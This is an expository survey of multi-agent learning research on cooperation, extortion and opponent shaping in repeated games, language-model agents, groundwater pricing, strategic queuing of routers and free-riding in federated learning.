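In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) built agents whose horizon covers many episodes. The paper calls one game of T steps an inner episode. The agents play B copies of the game in parallel, and each naive learner then revises its policy using the experience from all of them before the next inner episode begins. The learning-aware agent revises its own policy only after M inner episodes, which make up one meta-episode.

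A naive learner observes only the current inner episode and tries to maximise its reward within it. Its policy retains what it learned earlier, but it has no record of earlier episodes. A learning-aware agent observes the whole history of the meta-episode so far, so it can detect that a partner who defected in the first inner episode had begun to cooperate by the tenth. It maximises its total undiscounted reward over all M × T steps.

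The learning method, COALA-PG, is a policy gradient, which means that it makes actions more likely when high rewards follow them. The direction in which the policy changes is

∇J = E[Σ ∇log π(a | h) × (R_now + R_later)/B].

The sum covers every action a that the agent took in any of the B copies, and h is the history it had seen before acting. The term ∇log π(a | h) is the change to the policy that makes that action more likely. R_now is the reward the agent still collects in the same copy before the inner episode ends. R_later is its reward from all later inner episodes, summed over all B copies.

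R_later covers every copy because the naive learner pools its experience across them. Suppose there are 100 copies, and one act of cooperation lowers the agent's reward by 1 now but makes the naive learner slightly more cooperative, which later raises the agent's reward by 0.02 in each copy. The total gain is 2, so cooperating is worthwhile. A method that counted only the copy where the agent cooperated would weigh a gain of 0.02 against a loss of 1, and the agent would learn to defect. When Meulemans and colleagues trained agents with a gradient that left out the other copies, the whole group ended up defecting. The same happened with M-FOS, an earlier method that gives too much weight to the current episode.

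### How extortion turns into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues first studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 2. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. They calculated the expected returns exactly and repeated the experiment with 32 random seeds.

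A learning-aware agent learned to extort a naive learner, even if the learning-aware agent had started out by always defecting. An extortion strategy makes cooperation the other player's best response but gives the extorter most of the gain. William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of such strategies in 2012. With these payoffs, one such strategy is to cooperate five times in seven after the other player cooperates and always defect after the other player defects.

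Each time the naive learner cooperates, it loses 1 and gains 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43, in the next round, so it learns to always cooperate. The table gives the average payoffs per round under this strategy.

| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two constant defectors | 0 | 0 |
| Extortioner and a naive learner that has learned to cooperate | 1.29 | 0.43 |
| Two constant cooperators | 1 | 1 |
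| Two extortioners | 0 | 0 |

The naive learner does better than it would under mutual defection, but it gets only a third as much as the extortioner. The agent with the longer horizon takes more here because its partner adapts to it, whereas in the fishery models the impatient user took the larger share because its patient neighbour held back.

This kind of extortion works only on a partner with some patience. The reward for cooperating arrives one round later, so a learner that discounts from round to round will cooperate with this extortioner only if its discount factor is above 0.7. An agent that counted only the current round would always defect, and nobody could extort it. Naive learners, which Meulemans and colleagues describe as short-sighted, are short-sighted only compared with an agent that plans across episodes.

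In the second experiment, two agents that had learned to extort naive learners met each other, and both became cooperative. The last row of the table shows why extortion can't last in such a pair. Both agents defect after any defection and sometimes defect after cooperation, so cooperation dies out and each ends up with an average payoff of 0. But each still rewards the other for cooperating. If one of them begins to forgive one defection in ten, its average payoff rises to about 0.08, so it learns to be more forgiving, and so does its partner.

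In the third experiment, naive and learning-aware agents trained in a pool, each against all the others. The learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other, but when a pool contained only learning-aware agents, they could not escape mutual defection.

### Why the naive learners are needed

In a pool without naive learners, no agent's policy changes during a meta-episode, so a long horizon doesn't help an agent that always defects. It never observes others learning to defect in response to its defection, or learning to cooperate in response to conditional cooperation. If its partners also always defect, each act of cooperation reduces its payoff by 1 and brings no later benefit.

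A constant defector earns nothing from naive learners, because they learn to defect too, while an extortioner earns up to 1.29 a round in the example above. The extortioner also loses nothing against constant defectors, since it never cooperates with them. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that permanent defection is no longer an equilibrium in the mixed pool. Naive partners lead a learning-aware agent to move from defection towards extortion, and learning-aware partners lead it to move from extortion towards cooperation. Cooperation depends on both kinds of partner, so a pool made up only of learning-aware agents, which have the longer horizon, would do worse.

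The same explanation accounts for a puzzling result with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a method Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent calculates how its actual partner's policy would change if the partner took a few naive learning steps, although there are no naive learners around it. Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but earned little when they looked many steps ahead.

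With a short look-ahead, the simulated partner still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, so both pressures are present. After many simulated steps, the simulated partner has become an ordinary naive learner, so the agent plans to extort a naive learner even though its real partner isn't one. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by pairing a policy from agents that looked 20 steps ahead with a new naive learner, which it extorted. They restored much of the lost cooperation by adding back the effect of the partner's current policy. Looking further into another agent's learning therefore made these pairs worse off when the simulated partner became too different from the real one.

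However, a mixed pool may not need a separate class of naive learners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that adapt to a partner within a single 100-round episode. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against an opponent with five randomly chosen cooperation probabilities. It had to infer which kind of opponent it faced from the opponent's moves alone.

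These agents came to cooperate with each other under two different learning methods. Cooperation failed when Weis and colleagues either removed the random opponents or told each agent who it was playing. An agent that knows its opponent from the start has no reason to watch how the opponent behaves and adjust, so the other agents have no way to influence it.

Weis and colleagues also trained the steps separately. An agent trained only against random opponents learned to find a good response to each one within an episode. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort it. Two such extortioners then learned to cooperate with each other. Adjustment within an episode had replaced the naive learner, so neither agent needed a horizon longer than one episode. This study shares several researchers with the 2024 one and covers only the prisoner's dilemma,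 so it refines the earlier explanation more than it independently confirms it.

### A river that someone has to clean

Meulemans and colleagues also tested neural-network agents in CleanUp-lite, a two-player version of a game from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. Apples in an orchard next to a river grow more slowly as the river becomes more polluted. A player can pick apples or spend time cleaning the river. It can also zap the other player, who then can't move, pick or clean for a while.

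A player alone would divide its time between cleaning and picking. With two players, each does best if the other cleans, because both can pick the extra apples. The shared resource is the clean river, and players show restraint by giving up picking time to maintain it. In Commons Harvest, agents instead preserve the supply by leaving apples on the ground.

The learning-aware agents, which had the longer planning horizon, exploited naive learners by getting them to do significantly more of the cleaning. The naive learners also learned to zap less. The river was cleaner and there were more apples, and even the naive learners earned more than they did with partners trained by the older methods.

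When Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents in a mixed pool, those agents divided the cleaning more fairly with one another than agents trained by the older methods did. They also zapped each other less than learning-aware agents and naive learners zapped each other. These results come from five random seeds. The games had two players, so each player's cleaning had a large and visible effect on its partner. Results from experiments with more players are less encouraging.

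### A commons with three to five players

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, extended shaping to groups of three to five agents. Their learning-aware agent, SHAPER, revises its policy only after a trial of 1,000 episodes with 100 rounds each, so it counts rewards over 100,000 rounds. The naive learners update after every episode and use a discount factor of 0.96, which gives an effective horizon of 25 rounds.

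One of their games is a tragedy of the commons in which enough players must cooperate to save the resource. If they do, everyone gains 5. Each cooperator gives up 3 whether or not the group succeeds.

| | Enough players cooperate | Too few cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −3 |
| Defect | 5 | 0 |

A player gains from cooperating only when its own contribution decides the outcome. Since it gives up 3 for a possible 5, it needs at least a 60% chance of doing so. The next table shows the highest possible value of this chance when all players choose independently and cooperate with the same probability.

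| Players | Cooperators needed | Highest chance of being decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 44% |
| 5 | 3 | 38% |

The chance never reaches 60%, so naive learners that begin by choosing at random learn to defect. To save the resource, the players need different roles. In the three-player game, for example, two can always cooperate while the third free-rides, which gives the cooperators 2 each and the free rider 5. If one player always defects, each of the remaining two does better by cooperating if the other does so more than 60% of the time. An agent that can influence how the others learn may therefore try to become the free rider by steering them into cooperating.

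Souly and colleagues found that a single SHAPER exploited its naive partners in all four of their three-player games. Shaping generally gave the group a higher total payoff than naive learning did, but the advantage shrank in larger groups. SHAPER had particular trouble in the tragedy of the commons and the stag hunt, two games in which most players must cooperate before anyone benefits.

The effect of adding more learning-aware agents depended on the game. In the group version of the prisoner's dilemma, total payoff was highest when about a third of the players were SHAPERs. It fell when SHAPERs became a majority, because they exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In a snowdrift game, where a single player can clear the road for everyone, adding more SHAPERs helped by making it clearer which naive learner would do the work.

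In the three-player commons, two SHAPERs coordinated. One cooperated and the other defected, which left the naive learner to provide the second contribution. With more players or more SHAPERs, they failed to coordinate, even though Souly and colleagues kept the most successful groups of SHAPERs together from one generation to the next, which should have made coordination easier. So it isn't established that extortion leads to cooperation in larger groups, as it does with two players. The resource in this game also resets every round, so a failure does no lasting damage. In a fishery, depletion would leave the players less time to find their roles.

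### Language models that shape each other

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the two-player experiment with copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model. The model receives a description of the game and the last moves, and outputs its choice as a single token. One copy, the naive learner, updates after each episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updates after five episodes and also receives a running count of each outcome. Its horizon of 100 rounds is short compared with SHAPER's but still includes several of its partner's updates.

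After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives the average payoff per round in three of the games.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive partner of the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper defected almost all the time while its partner kept cooperating. This is more extreme than the extortion that Meulemans and colleagues describe. An extorted learner cooperates because that is its best response, but this partner had learned badly, since it would have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. This is possibly because a model that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it has little chance to learn that defecting earns more.

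The training record fits that explanation. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, which kept the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly. Partners that began with only a 25% chance of cooperating ended up almost as badly off as the others, although the shaper had to cooperate with them for longer first. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner a summary of past play but not the longer horizon, it did not shape its partner effectively.

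In the stag hunt, both players do best if they hunt together, so the shaper had no reason to exploit its partner. About 90% of the pairs of naive learners settled on the worse outcome, while every pair with a shaper reached the better one. The shaper had the same ability in both games, and the payoffs determined whether its partner benefited.

Changing the shaper's goal had a similar effect. Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's own reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma until it was the shaper's best outcome. The pair then cooperated, and the naive learner earned 2.86 a round instead of 0.10. When the researchers instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, in the new equilibrium the shaper cooperated and its partner defected.

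The experiments paired each shaper with a naive learner, so they do not show whether two language-model shapers would lead each other to cooperate. They also used one small model and did not let the players talk. A larger model might notice that it is being exploited, or might be better at exploiting others.

### A water agency with a long horizon

A farsighted party can also steer others in ways that benefit them. *Stackelberg Games of Water Extraction* (Jean-Marie, Tidball and colleagues, 2017) models an agency that sets the price rule for users of an underground water reserve. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and the others respond. The agency wants to maximise the users' discounted profits, while the myopic users maximise only this year's profit.

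Let G be the water level, R the yearly recharge from rain and U the total amount the users pump. Next year's level is G + R − U. The cost per unit of water rises as the level falls, and the agency chooses which level counts. In a simplified form of the rule, the cost depends on

G + R − nU,

where n lies between 0 and 1. If n is 0, this year's pumping doesn't affect this year's price. If n is 1, the price depends on the level after everyone has pumped, so a user who takes more immediately pays more for every unit. The users still ignore the future, but part of the future damage now appears in this year's bill.

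In one example, two users share a resource that recharges by 1 unit a year. A user who pumps u units earns u − u²/2 before costs, and each unit costs 0.9 minus a tenth of the relevant level. The long-run values below come from the model's formulas.

| Price rule | Long-run water level | Each user pumps | Each user's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| n = 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.150 |

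In a steady state, the users pump the same amount under either rule, because they pump what the rain replaces. But with n = 1 the reserve is fuller, so water is cheaper to extract and they earn 20% more.

The users' profits fall before they rise. If the agency switches from n = 0 to n = 1 when the level is 3, each user's profit drops from 0.125 to about 0.089 in the first year and doesn't pass its old value until the seventh. The switch raises the users' total discounted profit only if the agency's discount factor is above about 0.91, an effective horizon of 11 years. An agency as impatient as its users would not change the price rule. *The Stackelberg games of water extraction with myopic agents*, a later version of the work, reports the same pattern. The best price makes users respond to one another's pumping when the agency is very patient, but not when its discount factor is near 0.

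A constant rule isn't always best. When the cost of water depends more steeply on the level, Jean-Marie and colleagues found cases where the constant rule that satisfies the usual conditions for an optimum was not even the best constant rule. In their simulations, a rule that changed with the water level produced cycles. Simulations in the later work suggest that the best policy may switch when the water level crosses a threshold.

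Unlike a learning-aware agent, the agency can set the price by authority and knows exactly how the users will respond, because they do not learn. It leaves them better off because their profit is its goal. A learning-aware agent with the same foresight that sought its own reward would have no reason to do that.

In another groundwater study, Tidball and Jean-Marie (2026) drop the agency and let users learn about each other. Each farsighted user forms a conjecture about how the other will behave, plans its pumping accordingly, and revises the conjecture after seeing what the other does. When this process settles, the water level matches the steady state of an efficient joint plan, given a suitable weighting of the users' profits. A plan is efficient if no other plan could make one user better off without hurting the other. The result is similar for myopic users. Learning about others may therefore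 matter on a real shared stock even when no one has a long horizon, although users who reach the same final water level as the joint plan may not have done as well along the way as they would have under it.

### Cooperation without foresight

All the explanations so far rely on an agent that looks further ahead or on agents that infer what their partner is doing. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) obtained lasting cooperation from selfish learners that do neither and differ only in how fast they learn.

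In the main simulation, each of 2,500 agents plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other agent. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by 1. A strategy consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity, p, is the chance of cooperating after the other player has cooperated, and forgiveness, q, is the chance of cooperating after the other player has defected. At each learning step, every agent shifts both probabilities in the direction that most increases its own average payoff. Its learning rate determines how far they shift.

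An extra act of cooperation raises the other player's chance of cooperating next time by r = p − q, using that player's p and q. It is therefore worthwhile only if r is greater than the ratio of cost to benefit, which is 0.5 here. The ratio is the same in the prisoner's dilemma of Meulemans and colleagues, and the extortioner described earlier is above this threshold, with an r of 5/7. In Wolfe and Plotkin's population, strategies start out random, with an average r of zero, so almost everyone begins by learning to cooperate less.

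When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in constant defection, with payoffs near zero. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 but had the same average, the agents moved towards generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and here forgives about half of all defections. Two players who use it earn 0.499 a round, almost the same as two constant cooperators.

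Cooperation recovers because of the slow learners. Fast learners soon give up both reciprocity and forgiveness, so most opponents are defecting by the time the slow learners have changed much. Against constant defectors, forgiveness greatly reduces a learner's payoff, but reciprocity has almost no effect because it matters only after an opponent has cooperated. Forgiveness therefore falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. Some slow learners lose their forgiveness but keep their reciprocity, which leaves them close to tit-for-tat. Once there are enough of them, cooperating again brings a higher payoff than defecting, and the rest of the population follows.

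Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by changing the learning rates at the point where nobody forgave any longer. The outcome depended on how much reciprocity had survived until then. A population that had reached this point with varied rates still went on to cooperate when they gave everyone the same, sufficiently low rate, while one that had reached it with a single rate still ended in defection when they introduced varied rates.

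Variation also made cooperation more robust. In 500 simulations for each type of population, Wolfe and Plotkin pushed random parts of a cooperating population away from generous tit-for-tat. Populations with varied rates always recovered full reciprocity, while those with a single rate never did. But in groups of ten the outcome often depended on chance, and when the benefit of cooperation was too small relative to its cost, no amount of variation could sustain it. Varied rates are also not the only way to preserve reciprocity, since small random errors in learning led a large population with a single rate to cooperate, though not an isolated pair.

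This weakens the case that cooperation among selfish learners needs agents that plan for how others will learn, but it doesn't show that patience is unnecessary. Wolfe and Plotkin call their learners myopic because each makes only local improvements and ignores how the others will change. Yet each improves its average payoff over an endless game, where the next round counts as much as the current one. With these payoffs, an agent with a discount factor below 0.5 would gain nothing by cooperating, even with a perfect reciprocator.

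A shared stock might not last long enough for this kind of recovery. Cooperation returns only after a period in which nobody forgives and most agents defect, and in the main simulation all the agents became fully reciprocal only after 5,800 learning steps. Defection during that period doesn't change the payoffs available in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the four-player fishery at the start of this report, a single round in which everyone took a full share would have left nothing to regrow.

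## Shared servers and pooled training data

Overfishing leaves fewer fish for next year, but nobody can use up a server. Its capacity in one second disappears whether or not anyone uses it, and the same capacity is there again in the next. What carries over is the backlog of unfinished work. Users who crowd onto one machine while others stand idle lengthen that backlog for everyone, including themselves. (Prepaid credit for an online service does run down, and the next section covers language-model agents that share it.)

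### Routers that compete for servers

Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, study routers that send packets of data to a set of shared servers. Each router keeps a queue of waiting packets, and every time step runs as follows:

1. Router i receives a new packet with probability λ_i.
2. Each router with packets waiting sends its oldest one to a server of its choice.
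3. Server j picks out the oldest packet it has received and processes it with probability μ_j.
4. All other packets go back to their routers. A router learns only whether its own packet got through.

The system is stable if the expected number of waiting packets stays below a fixed limit forever. A central scheduler that knows all the rates can achieve this if, for every k, the k fastest servers together process packets faster than they arrive at the k busiest routers. Enough total capacity does not guarantee stability, because a router can send only one packet per step. If a router receives a packet in half of all steps, it needs a server that succeeds more than half the time, and a hundred servers that each succeed a third of the time would not be enough.

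Without a central scheduler, the routers interfere with one another, and the price of anarchy measures the resulting loss. In *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queueing Systems*, Tardos defines it for ordinary games as the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost possible with coordination. For routers, it is the capacity they need divided by the capacity they would need with a central scheduler.

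Gaitonde and Tardos assume that each router is a no-regret learner. A router's regret over a period is the number of packets it would have cleared by always using the single best server, minus the number it cleared. If a router clears 5,000 packets in 10,000 steps and the best server would have cleared 5,050, its regret is 50, or 0.005 per step. A no-regret learner's regret per step shrinks towards zero as the period grows. Many standard learning algorithms are no-regret learners.

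At each step, the regret comparison tests whether a packet would have cleared at another server, given everything that had happened so far. It does not include how that different choice would have changed later congestion. A no-regret learner has no discount factor and counts every packet equally, however late it clears, so it is myopic only because it ignores how its choices change the system.

### Why myopic routers can need twice the capacity

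Suppose a central scheduler could handle the traffic with just over 100 units of server capacity. The table shows how much capacity guarantees stability without a central scheduler, if all servers speed up by the same factor.

| How the routers choose servers | Capacity that guarantees stability |
|---|---|
| Central scheduler | just over 100 |
| Each router picks the fixed strategy that is best for it in the long run | just over 158 |
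| No-regret learning | just over 200 |

These figures cover the worst case, and many systems need less.

The proof of the factor of 2 follows packets above a certain age, which have priority at every server. Suppose that k routers still hold such old packets at the end of a long period. Let C be the number of packets that the k fastest servers could have processed in that time, and let A be the part of C from steps when a router had sent the server an old packet. Because old packets have priority, the servers processed at least A old packets.

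In the other C − A cases, the server could have processed an old packet, but none was there. If we match each of the k routers with one of the k servers, each router could have used all the missed chances at its server, since its old packets would have had priority. Each router has almost no regret, so it must have cleared about that many packets elsewhere. Together, the k routers therefore cleared about C − A old packets or more.

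The number of old packets cleared is thus at least A and also at least about C − A, so it is at least about half of C. If half the capacity exceeds the rate at which packets arrive, a large backlog tends to shrink. Gaitonde and Tardos apply this argument to packets of every age at once. They then use Robin Pemantle and Jeffrey Rosenthal's theorem that a quantity stays bounded on average if it tends to fall whenever it is large and doesn't jump too wildly.

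In a small example, routers with no regret waste nearly half the capacity. Ten routers each receive a packet in 11% of steps. One server always succeeds, and nine others succeed 9% of the time. Total capacity is therefore 1.81 packets per step, while an average of 1.1 arrive. If every router always uses the fast server, each clears a packet in 10% of steps. A router using a slow server would have cleared one in only 9%, so no router has any regret, but the total backlog grows by an average of one packet every ten steps. With 100 routers in the same pattern, the system still fails even though it has 1.96 times the capacity its traffic requires.

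The guarantee also depends on servers giving priority to older packets. If servers choose at random among the packets they receive, no constant factor of extra capacity is enough. Gaitonde and Tardos construct systems in which the capacity needed grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of routers. In these systems, routers with little traffic fill up the fast servers, and a busy router can't catch up. With priority, a busy router's packets move to the front as they age.

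### A router that counts the long run

*Virtues of Patience in Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2020) begins with two routers and two servers. Each router receives a packet in 51% of steps. The first server always succeeds, and the second succeeds 49% of the time. If both routers always use the first server, each clears a packet in about half of all steps. Neither has any regret, but 102 packets arrive every 100 steps and only 100 leave. After 10,000 steps, about 200 packets are waiting.

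Now suppose that one router sends a tenth of its packets to the slow server. When both routers are busy, they can clear about 104.9 packets every 100 steps, which is enough to keep both backlogs small. By the no-regret measure, the first router does worse whenever it uses the slow server. But the other router can then clear its packets sooner, so its packets are younger. This gives the first router's packets priority more often at the fast server, and the first router gets faster service overall.

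Gaitonde and Tardos define a patient router as one that fixes the probability of using each server so as to minimise how fast its oldest packet ages in the long run. With one router and one server, the age rises by 1 each step, and each success lowers it by 1/λ on average. If packets arrive faster than the server can process them, the long-run rate is therefore

1 − μ/λ.

For a group of routers whose backlogs age together, μ becomes the expected number of packets they clear per step, and λ becomes their combined arrival rate. When both routers in the example always use the fast server, the age of their oldest packets grows by 1 − 1/1.02, or about 0.02, steps per step, so after 10,000 steps those packets will have waited about 200 steps.

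When every router is patient and plays its best response to the others, having e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the capacity a scheduler needs guarantees stability. The remaining loss comes from collisions. If n routers choose at random among n equal servers, the chance that a server receives no packet is (1 − 1/n)^n. This is 25% for two servers and 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or 37%, as n grows. When n is large, only about 63% of the servers are working at any time, and 1/0.63 is about 1.58.

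Gaitonde and Tardos prove that no equilibrium is worse by taking the routers whose backlogs age fastest and gradually shifting their choices towards an even pattern like this one. They show that the shift never makes the group clear packets faster, so the original equilibrium must do at least as well as the even pattern, whose performance is easy to calculate. *The Price of Anarchy of Strategic Queuing Systems* (Gaitonde and Tardos, 2023) reports that both factors are the best possible and attributes part of the loss under no-regret learning to myopia.

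The factor of 1.58 applies once routers have reached an equilibrium in fixed strategies, but it does not establish that they can learn to reach one. Tardos first guessed that a stricter kind of regret might help, one that compares a router's results with those it would have had by using another server all along. She notes that Flore Sentenac, Etienne Boursier and Vianney Perchet showed this guess to be wrong, and she leaves open which learning method would work.

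### Patient and myopic routers together

Neither theorem covers a group that mixes patient routers with no-regret learners. The results below are new calculations for particular cases, using the formula for ageing.

In the two-router example, one patient router is enough to keep both backlogs bounded. If it uses the slow server a tenth of the time, the myopic router keeps sending everything to the fast server without regret, because it succeeds there at least 51% of the time, compared with at most 49% at the slow server.

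The earlier system of ten routers needs more than one. The table assumes that the myopic routers always use the fast server.

| Patient routers | Their strategy | Growth in total backlog per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 packets |
| 1 | Sends about 98% of its packets to a slow server | 12 packets |
| 2 | Each sends 60% of its packets to a different slow server | None |

A single patient router almost stops using the fast server, because this slows the ageing of its oldest packet from 0.09 to 0.01 per step. The other nine routers benefit just as much without changing anything. A second patient router makes the system stable for everyone.

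Only the patient routers adjust, as only the patient users did in the fishery models. But their neighbours don't respond by taking more, since they were already sending every packet they could to the fast server. The patient routers also recover what they give up, because clearing other routers' packets reduces later competition. Once the system is stable, the formula treats all routers as equally well off, so it can't show whose packets wait longer.

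### Servers that can hold a packet

In these models, a server that fails to process a packet sends it back at once. Real servers can usually hold a few packets, so *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) gives each server room for one. The server keeps trying to process that packet and rejects all others until it succeeds. A router counts its packet as a success as soon as a server accepts it.

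This small change makes slow servers much more useful. Without buffers, a router that receives a packet in half of all steps can't keep up if its servers succeed only a third of the time, however many there are. With buffers, two such servers are enough if the router alternates between them. Each then has two attempts to finish a packet before the next one arrives, so it is free with probability 1 − (2/3)², or 56%.

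Abel and colleagues proved that no-regret learners keep a system of routers and shared servers stable if total capacity is more than three times total traffic and every router receives packets in fewer than half of all steps. This holds even if the servers don't give older packets priority. They also found a case that needs capacity of twice the traffic, which left open how much capacity between two and three times the traffic is required in general.

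Palma Foster and Tardos (2026), in *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge*, closed that gap. They proved that the factor needed in the worst case is exactly

1/(1 − λ_max),

where λ_max is the highest arrival rate that any router may have. For 100 units of traffic, this gives 200 units of capacity when λ_max is 0.5, 111 when it is 0.1, and 101 when it is 0.01. Myopia therefore costs very little when the traffic comes from many small users. (The comparison here is with total traffic. Even a perfect scheduler may need slightly more capacity than that, because both buffers can be full when a packet arrives.)

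The worst case involves only one router, so competition does not cause it. Suppose a router picks at random among many very slow servers with a combined rate of C. The chance that its chosen server is free is about C/(1 + C). To keep up with arrivals at rate λ, it needs C to be greater than λ/(1 − λ), which is 1/(1 − λ) times the arrival rate. The router needs the extra capacity because it sometimes picks a server that is still working on one of its earlier packets. A router that planned ahead would give each server time to finish.

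Palma Foster and Tardos found that a single no-regret learner with a constant backlog clears at least 77% as many packets as the best possible plan. In their simulations, EXP3, a standard no-regret algorithm, came close to the worst-case pattern of choices. But groups often do better than their worst case. When Abel and colleagues simulated three routers and three servers using EXP3, backlogs began to grow steadily only once traffic passed about 90% of capacity.

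Penalties can also restrain myopic users. Baudin, Scarsini and Venel (2023), in *Strategic Behavior and No-Regret Learning in Queueing Systems*, study players who prefer to submit jobs as late as possible but incur a penalty if a job misses its deadline. A late job returns to the player and joins the queue in the next period. They prove that the system is stable with myopic players if the penalty is high enough. If the players use a learning algorithm based on a standard no-regret method, the required penalty depends on the number of jobs in the system. Like the price rule in the groundwater model, the penalty leads users who consider only the present to account for future consequences.

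### When the users of a congested system are impatient

*On the Effect of Time Preferences on the Price of Anarchy* (Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis, 2025) studies congestion among agents that discount future rewards. Many agents repeatedly choose among several jobs, as food couriers choose between districts. Job i pays r_i when it is finished, after a time τ_i that depends on how crowded the system is.

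A reward that arrives after time t is worth e^(−βt) of its full value, where β measures impatience. An agent that always repeats job i therefore receives a total discounted value of

r_i/(e^(βτ_i) − 1).

An agent that doesn't discount chooses the job with the highest reward per unit of time, r_i/τ_i. An impatient agent values long jobs less, even when they give more reward per unit of time, because it has to wait longer for each reward.

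Li and colleagues compare the group's average pay in equilibrium with the most that a central planner could achieve. If τ is the longest time a job can take, including waiting, the price of anarchy is

1 + (e^(βτ) − 1)/(βτ).

| βτ | Value that remains when the longest job pays out | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Nearly all | 2 |
| 1 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 5% | 7.4 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 30.5 |

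The last column has no upper limit, so impatient agents can lose almost all the reward a planner could have earned them. Part of this loss reflects a difference in goals, because the planner values rewards equally whenever they arrive. With power-law discounting, where a reward's value falls as a power of the delay, the price of anarchy is 2 whenever agents settle into a steady pattern. Their choices about the distant future are then close to those of patient agents.

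These results assume that running a job more often never makes it quicker. The assumption can fail when different jobs need the same resource, and impatience may then create new equilibria. In one example, a long job takes 3 hours and gives a reward of 148, and a short one takes half an hour and gives 2.7. The long job uses twice as much of the shared resource as the short one. A reward loses 63% of its value with each hour of delay. The table applies Li and colleagues' formulas, treating their units of time as hours.

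| | Everyone does long jobs | Everyone does short jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a long job, including waiting | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Time for a short job, including waiting | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Discounted value of always doing long jobs | 2.77 | 0.37 |
| Discounted value of always doing short jobs | 1.58 | 0.43 |
| Group's total pay per hour | 74 | 2.7 |

Both columns are stable equilibria. Agents that do short jobs return to the queue more often, so a long job takes 6 hours instead of 4. An impatient agent then prefers the short job, although the group earns 27 times less. Agents that did not discount future rewards would choose the long job in both columns, so only the left-hand equilibrium would remain.

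Li and colleagues also find an unstable equilibrium between the two, where about a quarter of the agents do long jobs. If slightly more agents do long jobs, the rest switch to them too, and if slightly fewer do, they all end up doing short ones. Where a group of learners ends up can therefore depend on where it started, as in the collapse game.

All agents in this study discount at the same rate, but its equations can also describe a mixed group. An agent that doesn't discount always chooses the long job here. If slightly more than a quarter of the agents are that patient, the wait becomes short enough for the impatient ones to prefer long jobs too, and the whole group reaches the better equilibrium. If only a tenth are patient, the others stay with short jobs, and each patient agent earns about 25 an hour while each impatient one earns 1.4.

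In the fishery, the impatient user landed more fish because impatience led it to take a larger share of the stock. In this example, impatience leads agents to choose lower-paid work, so the patient agents earn more whatever the mix of the two types.

### Free-riding on data that nobody uses up

Training data differ from fish and servers because one organisation can use a data set without leaving less for the others. Pooled data are therefore not strictly a commons in the sense used so far. The danger is that too few members contribute, as when players in CleanUp-lite left the river for someone else to clean.

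Federated learning lets organisations such as hospitals train a model together without sharing their data. Each member trains on its own records and sends only the resulting model updates to a coordinator, which combines them into a shared model. A hospital that trains on few or none of its records avoids the work of preparing them and running the computation, and it is a free rider if it still receives the finished model.

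*Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2021) treats cross-silo federated learning as a repeated game, in which members retrain a shared model repeatedly because their local data keep changing. In each round, every member chooses how much of its data to use, aiming to minimise its total discounted cost over all rounds. Members can have different discount factors, so the game can represent groups with mixed planning horizons. The paper derives a cooperative strategy that minimises the number of free riders while increasing the amount of data used for training.

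A simpler, invented example shows how patience affects who contributes. Suppose ten hospitals share a model. Each hospital that contributes gives up 4 and makes the model worth 1 more to every member, including itself. In a single round, no hospital contributes, because it would give up 4 to gain 1. If all ten contributed, each would be 6 better off.

Now suppose the game repeats and k hospitals agree to contribute until one of them stops, after which the others stop for good. Each hospital gets k − 4 per round while all k contribute. If it stops, it gets k − 1 in that round and nothing afterwards. By the formula for permanent retaliation, it keeps contributing if its discount factor is at least 3/(k − 1).

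| Contributors | Discount factor each needs | Each contributor's gain per round | Each free rider's gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 6 | – |
| 7 | 0.50 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

If three of the ten hospitals have a discount factor of 0.3, an agreement among all ten will fail. The other seven can still cooperate if their discount factors are at least 0.5. Each of the seven then gets 3 per round, which is 3 less than under full cooperation, while each of the three impatient hospitals gets 7, which is 1 more.

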